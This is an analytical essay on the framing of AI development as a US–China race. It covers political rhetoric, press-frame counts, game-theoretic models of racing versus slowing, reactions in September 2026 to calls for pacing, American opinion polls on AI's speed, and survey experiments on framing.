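American officials of both parties took up the idea. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who said President Biden's senior staff had told them privately that every move was meant to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

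The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, had the tagline "Winning the Race" on its cover. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the plan as a strategy to build AI infrastructure quickly and achieve technological supremacy. The administration also promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", so the race became a reason to have fewer rules. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that such talk weakens regulation at home and reduces international agreements to toothless statements of principle.

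### How often the press used the image

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, has twice counted press descriptions of AI development as a race. Its researchers first searched more than 4,000 articles, published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of a race between governments or companies. They recorded whether each writer was explaining the world, urging change or criticising the race metaphor itself. Most were explaining, though the share who urged change or criticised the metaphor was growing. The Americans most often associated with urging change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

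The larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. About 125,000 of them mentioned AI, and the study compared the competition frame with three others.

| Frame | What it describes | Occurrences, 2012 to 2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between two or more actors | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
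| World without work | AI replacing human labour | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | AI creating enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four frames, but more than 95 percent of the articles about AI used none of them. Many were ordinary financial reports. The competition frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. The number of articles using it was still high in 2020 mainly because the press was writing far more about AI.

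The figures are also weaker evidence about China than they seem. The search looked for AI within 20 characters of words such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "competition". It would therefore count a story about Google and Amazon competing for customers, and might count an announcement of a student contest. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 30 percent of the occurrences.

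These counts end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and later research has focused on who promotes the image of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using this image in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes Andreessen's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, calls the arms race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

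The companies' interest is a good reason to check what they say about China. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies with earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from rivalry and exaggerated foreign threats. They add that some people promoting the race probably believe in it.

### What winning would mean

Calling AI development a race implies that it has a finish line and one winner, and that only speed counts. Whether it has a finish line depends on what a country hopes to win. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory, which is more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. A government that wants military supremacy has reason to keep its best systems away from other countries, which might leak them or smuggle chips to the enemy. One that wants economic supremacy may prefer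 to sell as widely as it can.

Two officials who both want to "win" can disagree about whether to sell chips to China. The administration that published "Winning the Race" also let Nvidia resume selling some chips there, which Phenomenal World reports angered Washington's national security experts. The sales are easier to defend as business than as preparation for an arms race.

There is no agreed way to tell who is ahead. Lewis lists research spending, manufacturing, business adoption and military systems as possible measures, and says a careful selection "can present whatever story one wants". He prefers revenue and market share, which suit a contest between companies but would not reveal a secret laboratory about to build superintelligence.

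The idea of a single winner does not fit most technologies, including the combustion engine. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and predicts many overlapping arms races instead of one between the United States and China. Describing AI development as a race also leaves out the possibility that everyone loses, which Rendall and colleagues consider crucial. If AI escapes human control, it matters little which country built it.

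Developing AI faster is less of an advantage when rivals can steal the result. The break-ins that Christiano described suggest that a leading company with poor security may be producing research that its rival can use.

### The case that there is a race

The image of a race fits best if superintelligence is near. With most technologies, a country that comes second can catch up later, but AI that improves itself might widen a small lead until the other side has no time to respond. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think such AI could make a nuclear deterrent useless by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a leak-proof missile defence. The race would then have a finish line and a winner. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to erase any advantage. Even so, a government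 can fear the danger without being sure it is real.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a careful argument for racing in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The country could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on alignment during an intelligence explosion, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner takes the danger of AI seriously, and his argument depends on China continuing to develop AI, not on China being reckless. Amodei uses similar reasoning when he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

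Rendall and colleagues list other things that would have to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. It would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly might also help a dictator at home. Finally, the US government would have to want to use its lead for safety, which is the most doubtful assumption. A lead makes AI safer only if whoever holds it gives up part of it, and leaders who fear losing a race will usually think their lead is too small for that.

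There is also evidence of real rivalry. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, criticise the rhetoric but accept that it "reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitions and companies' competition for researchers. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars generally reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many uses, but accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military AI.

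### The case against the image

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat the race story and an actual race as separate dangers. Either could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Even a false story can have these effects, because Americans who hurry for fear of China give Chinese leaders a reason to hurry too. Paul Scharre argues similarly in *Killer Apps* that the arms race narrative reflects "a mistaken view of the risks from AI" and adds new ones. In 2023 the British think tank Chatham House listed entrenched assumptions that misrepresent the evidence, including the idea that AI development is a race.

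Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, saying in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a related argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

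The evidence about China mostly covers its public statements and actions, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. It also addresses only part of the American worry. If China is not racing, the United States has little reason for a crash programme of its own, but China could still overtake it during a long pause.

Lewis calls military metaphors "a symptom of intellectual laziness". He writes that AI is a software tool that is "not easily made lethal" and that dozens of private companies develop it for profit. He is largely right about the companies, but his point about lethality is less convincing if, as Smith and Naam fear, models can help people design deadly viruses. Lewis also notes that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, though the internet changed the world too. That comparison works if AI is another general-purpose technology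 like the internet, but not if AI can take over its own development.

Strength in AI is harder to measure than the size of a battleship fleet, so two rival governments may each believe they are stronger. Rendall and colleagues warn that both might then enter a war expecting to win. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some states might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Taiwan adds to the risk because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed. Talk of a national contest may also encourage suspicion of people of Chinese descent, many of whom work for American AI companies.

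### Two games

Game theory helps show the assumptions behind the race metaphor. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or slow down, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one country's payoff for each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The other country's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
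|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival slows gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better by one point either way, so knowing the rival's intentions would not change the choice. Both countries race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed. A promise to slow down does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

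In the assurance game, what a country expects of its rival matters. If the rival slows with probability *q*, the average payoffs are

- racing: 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*
- slowing: 4*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 4*q*

Slowing is better when 4*q* > 1 + 2*q*, that is, when *q* is above 50 percent. A country that is 70 percent sure its rival will slow down gets 2.8 by slowing and 2.4 by racing. At 30 percent it gets 1.2 by slowing and 1.6 by racing. Whether both countries are slowing or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone, so two countries that would prefer to slow down together can go on racing because each fears the other will.

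The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in whether a country would rather win alone or slow down together. In a race, the aim is to win, so a runner whose opponent slows down should keep going and pull ahead. Calling AI a race therefore assumes that winning alone is better than slowing down together, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. A real footrace gives even less reason to cooperate, because runners gain nothing if they all slow down. Treating AI as an assurance game requires a reason to think winning alone would be worse than slowing down together, and the race comparison doesn't provide one.

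The danger of losing control can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma apply, except that if either country races, there is a chance *x* that AI escapes control and both get 0, the same as defeat. For simplicity, assume the risk disappears if both slow. Racing while the rival slows is then worth 4(1 − *x*), and slowing together is worth 3, so if *x* is above 25 percent, a country does better to slow when its rival slows. If *x* is 40 percent, a country should slow if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will. If *x* is 50 percent, it only needs to be more than a third sure.

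Treating extinction as no worse than defeat is an extreme value judgement, though some officials might make it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that leaders would accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. If the gap between extinction and defeat is as large as the gap between defeat and victory, which gives extinction a payoff of −4, the threshold drops from 25 to 12.5 percent. Two people can therefore agree about China and still disagree about whether to race, because one thinks AI is more dangerous or considers extinction worse.

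Watching countries or companies race does not show which of the two games they are in, because racing is the best response to a racing rival in both. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that if he slacked off, other companies' models would develop anyway. With everyone else so determined, he concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Whether he is in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what he would do if the others stopped.

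In TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier*, John Strand, who owns a security company, compares the AI race to the atomic arms race. But he also says that slowing down works only for someone who believes "the other guy is going to slow down too", which describes an assurance game, where each side prefers to slow down if the other does. If so, governments can help most by letting each other verify a slowdown, through inspections or reports on large data centres. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing even if the other slows down, inspections would also need penalties behind them.

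Real governments have more choices than the table allows. They can slow a little, watch what happens and adjust. Repeated choices make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish cheating by racing again. That works only if neither side can win permanently by speeding up once, so an intelligence explosion would make cooperation much harder to sustain.

### What Washington and Beijing said in September 2026

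Amodei's essay of 12 September made both governments respond to the idea of slowing down. He told CBS News the next day that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow too. President Trump answered the same day, "Whoever wins AI wins." On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

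Trump treated any slowdown as a gain for China, and reporters did not record him showing any interest in what he would do if China slowed too. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", though he promised that America would lead safely and responsibly. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

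Chinese responses varied more than some headlines suggested. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI and that all parties should work together. The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which said the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) also quotes the editorial's claim that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The editorial therefore argued against containment by citing the same danger that Amodei used to argue for a larger American lead.

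*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises more specific objections that Chinese researchers made in the Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models now. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also limiting China's access to computing power.

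The assurance game shows why her question is hard to answer. A bigger lead leaves the United States less badly off if it slows down alone. If its payoff for doing so rises from 0 to 0.5, with the others unchanged, slowing becomes worthwhile once the chance that China will also slow exceeds one in three, instead of one in two. But the chip controls that widen the lead also leave China further behind if it slows alone. If China's payoff for that falls from 0 to −1, it needs a chance of more than two in three that the United States will slow. A wider lead therefore makes an American slowdown easier but a Chinese one harder, and Amodei's third step needs both countries to slow. He might reply that China will not negotiate unless it is clearly behind, but the game does not model bargaining.

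Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. Trump had posted that he wanted AI kept "exactly where it is". *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) takes this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) says that Trump's position contrasted "even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping" and calls the White House and its allies lonely.

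The contrast between Xi's and Trump's remarks is weak evidence about what either country would do. Xi's phrase doesn't commit China to anything specific, and the country that is behind has more to gain from a general slowdown. Trump's public remarks may also have been firmer than his government's policy, since the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

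### Racing to the bottom and to the top

Critics of the AI race also use a race metaphor, the "race to the bottom", in which competitors drop their precautions one after another because each fears the others will do so first. Rendall and colleagues apply the phrase to safety practices and to the rules that govern them. A government can stop such a race among its own companies by regulating them all, but no authority governs both the United States and China. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the projects were run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

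Amodei's "Race to the Top" is meant to use the same kind of competition to encourage good practices. It is unlikely to spread slowdowns even among companies, and it may work even less well between countries. Engineers can refuse to work for a careless company, but a careless government does not have to recruit its rival's citizens. Countries do compete for influence, which gives Beijing a reason to sound more responsible than Washington. Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI and called for a global framework to govern the technology. But Beijing would also have a reason to be more careful only if other countries could inspect Chinese and American laboratories.

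## What polls show about the speed of AI

In a September 2026 poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27 percent said the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too fast", compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

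AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about the same share gave that rating to protecting workers. Roughly half gave it to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the ratings don't show what people would give up to stay ahead of China.

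Most people who want less speed would rather slow AI than stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published six days after Amodei's essay, found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23 percent chose another option or gave no opinion.

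A respondent who chose "slow down" might want a delay of six weeks or ten years. Even the 30 percent asked for less than the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which required scientists to agree that superintelligence would be safe.

### Did opinion move in September?

The share of people saying AI is advancing "too fast" apparently did not rise in September, as it should have if the warnings from company leaders had changed people's minds about speed. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has a figure from February, and YouGov (2026) has two from the spring.

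| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | Not reported | 2% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Chance alone can easily produce a four-point gap between two polls of AP-NORC's size, so the one-point difference between February and September is not evidence that opinion changed. YouGov asked similar but not identical questions three weeks apart, and the results differed by six points. Pew recorded 16 percent as "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everybody, which probably explains why AP-NORC has more people in the other two columns.

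Opinion had shifted earlier on a different question, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that it would, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By the end of September the figure was 53 percent.

Gallup has asked a similar question since 2023. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, so older people must have become less negative. Gallup's 2026 figure is well below Quinnipiac's, I would guess mainly because Gallup lets people answer that the harm and good are equal, which 52 percent did.

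The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed largely the same people twice (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share expecting AI to affect the country badly was 42 percent in February and March and 39 percent in June and July, a change small enough to be chance.

By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that worry is growing. In its poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious". This is compatible with Quinnipiac's flat result, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and people can become more afraid of rogue AI agents without expecting them to make daily life worse.

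The gap between the parties may also be growing, even though the total has held steady. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's poll in late September, the gap was 22 points. Trump came out against slowing down between the two polls, and Republicans may have followed him. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also shifted by party. Pew found that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Biden to Trump, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. But the two figures on speed come from different pollsters, and one of them would have to repeat its own question to confirm that the gap has grown.

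### How the wording changes the answer

Support for caution ranges from under a third to nearly nine in ten, depending on the question. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) report questions that offered only two answers. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, paid for its own survey. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether creating AI is wrong in itself.

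| What respondents considered | Result | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| Creating AI slowly and getting it right, or quickly and accepting mistakes | 77% slowly | Axios, May 2025 |
| A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful | Balara, December 2025 |
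| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% in favour | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Four options on the pace of development | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds in favour | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority in favour | Swartz, April 2026 |
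| Whether creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits | 49.5% disagree | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 |

The two-answer questions have no option for people who think the present pace is fine. They also describe one side as "careful" or wanting to "get it right", which few people will oppose.

The 86 percent support for safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" is limited evidence that people would give up something they want for safety. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so to them a slowdown is a benefit. A stronger test would mention something people want that a slowdown could delay, such as medical advances. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about in which more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57 percent to 16. The Axios poll comes closest to this test, since its slow option said that breakthroughs might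 be delayed, and 77 percent still chose it.

The polls differ most on support for a halt. Just under two thirds of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported a pause until safety is proven, but only 30 percent of Quinnipiac's chose to stop until safety can be evaluated, which is a weaker condition. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead. Many people will accept a pause when asked about it alone but prefer a milder option when one is offered. The surveys were a year apart and differed in other ways, so only a survey experiment could isolate the effect of offering that option.

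Nearly three quarters of the institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third backed both a pause and slow development. Those respondents may have wanted one after the other, or may have agreed with anything that sounded cautious.

Quinnipiac and Fox News, which are not campaigning for a pause, found even higher support for milder proposals, so the sponsor probably doesn't explain the high figure. An advocacy group has more influence over which questions get asked than over how people answer them. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Voters also wanted the most powerful systems built only if people can control them and shut them down, which amounts to a conditional ban.

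Polls on extinction vary just as much. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When YouGov presented Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence, without naming him, 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. Campaigners and accelerationists could therefore each quote an accurate figure that supports their side.

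### Competing with China

Americans want their country to lead in AI, but most don't feel strongly about it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54 percent called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The gap by age was wider, with 56 percent of people over 64 and 26 percent of those under 30 giving that answer.

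Only 12 percent of respondents told Pew that the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while 36 percent said China was ahead, 18 percent called the two about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Politicians who warn against losing the lead assume that voters think the United States has one. Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead would puzzle someone who thinks they are behind.

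Swartz's survey comes closest to measuring whether people want America to slow down even if China does not. A majority preferred stricter rules at the risk of losing the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when the question stated that risk. In March 2025, however, Change Research had found majorities for keeping the lead and for slowing China's progress. These answers are consistent if voters want both safety and the lead but put safety first when they can't have both. Stricter rules might slow America only slightly or not at all, though, so supporting them is not quite the same as supporting a unilateral slowdown.

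All these polls questioned Americans. An international slowdown would also depend on opinion elsewhere, which they cannot measure.

### Few voters put AI first

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) shows the sharpest contrast between what voters believe about AI and the issues they prioritize. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, and 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought this but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6 percent of all voters did name it.

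By subtraction, roughly 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and listed AI as a priority. That is about 7 percent of those who expected extinction, compared with 6 percent of all voters. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people made it a priority.

A voter who can pick only two issues may choose prices and health care and still care about AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Others may feel that their vote makes no difference. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

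In the AP Voter Poll for November's midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). All other issues, including AI, accounted for the remaining three in ten or so.

Public opinion on data centres, which people can see being built, supports Jain's view. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys, while expectations about AI's overall impact hardly changed. The Associated Press reported that data centres had become a prominent issue in major election races. Voters who block a data centre may slow AI a little, but their reasons may be unrelated to superintelligence.

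### How firm the opinions are

Annenberg's repeated interviews also show how consistently people answered. A correlation of 1 means that people's first answers perfectly predict their second, and 0 means that they don't help predict them. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. It was 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, so their general view of AI was about as steady as their reports of their own use. However, the 0.64 figure covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people who took both surveys and probably excludes those who were unsure.

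People's general feelings about AI are more stable than their positions on policies they have barely heard of. A third of Annenberg's respondents did not know whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, and 30 percent could not say how AI would affect competition with China. A pause raises harder questions than these, including how to enforce it, and 67 percent of Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. People who want AI to slow down may therefore still oppose a particular law once they learn who would enforce it.

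## What framing experiments have found

Polls show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they don't show whether words such as "race" or "pause" influenced that view. Survey experiments can test this. In most experiments on AI, people who read about its dangers became somewhat more worried straight afterwards. Few researchers checked whether the worry lasted or led anyone to act, and nobody appears to have tested the word "singularity".

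### Two early experiments

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two frames that journalists often apply to new technology. In March 2020, a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults read a definition of AI. One group also read a "social progress" sentence, which said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 for strong opposition to AI to 4 for strong support.

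Support averaged 2.59 among people who read a sentence about progress and 2.41 among those who read one about Pandora's box, a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group's average.

The researchers also showed some participants pictures, which had no clear effect by themselves but did affect support when combined with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the progress sentence came with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the Pandora's box sentence came with villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. That gap overstates the effect because it is between the highest and lowest of sixteen combinations. With about 120 people in each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points.

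Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested messages about an arms race between the United States and China. In June 2018 they told 2,000 American adults that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
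- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then judged two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

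Only the article that quoted Musk changed an answer, by reducing agreement with military investment. The size of the effect is unclear. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an online chapter from the Center for the Governance of AI, gives it as 27 percent, while the summary of the full survey says that support fell "slightly". A fall of 0.27 points on a scale of agreement could explain both descriptions, but that is a guess. The finding might also be due to chance, because three articles and two statements make six comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison will be statistically significant even if the articles have no effect. The Hawking article gave much the same warning and had no detectable effect.

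Even a reliable result would not show what race framing does, because Zhang and Dafoe were comparing arguments about how to respond to a race, and the control group had also read that one was beginning. They found that many respondents didn't accept the choice between investing more and cooperating that the race image implies. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated.

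### New words and new arguments

A single sentence is a weak test of framing because most people encounter frames in whole articles. In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words. Half read about AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the rest about its risks in the same areas. Another 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points, while the one about benefits raised it by 0.24.

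The risk article also increased agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. That was the question closest to the argument about speed. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points. The article about benefits changed neither.

These effects may be somewhat overestimated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so they were comparing careful participants with a mix of careful and careless ones. Each article also made several arguments, so it is impossible to tell which of them worked.

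*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of wording separately from the effect of argument. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory writing about AI. Some versions used language that made AI sound human. For example, one passage said of AI models that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read articles about catastrophic risk, which said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and that the clock was ticking. The final sample was 815 people who had passed a reading test, including 97 who read the articles about catastrophic risk.

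Before and after reading, participants answered questions about whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers, how well safety testing works, who is responsible for harm, and whether AI is good for society. The catastrophe articles changed their views substantially, while the human-sounding language had little or no effect. The finding on human-sounding language is stronger than a failure to find a difference, because Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that weighs the evidence for "no effect" against that for "some effect".

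Critics of emphasis framing experiments say they measure the effect of information, not wording. This result supports them, because readers barely responded when the vocabulary changed and the substance stayed the same. If the same is true of arguments about speed, a politician who says "race" instead of "competition" will change few minds, but describing what happens if China wins may change more. That is an extrapolation, though, because "race" implies an argument in a way that "think" may not.

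A live event may have a larger effect than an article. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The median estimate of that risk, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 percent to 70 percent after the event. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. But the respondents had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and they may have given the answer the speaker would like.

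### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of apocalyptic language object that it draws attention away from harm AI does now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. The British House of Lords said exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

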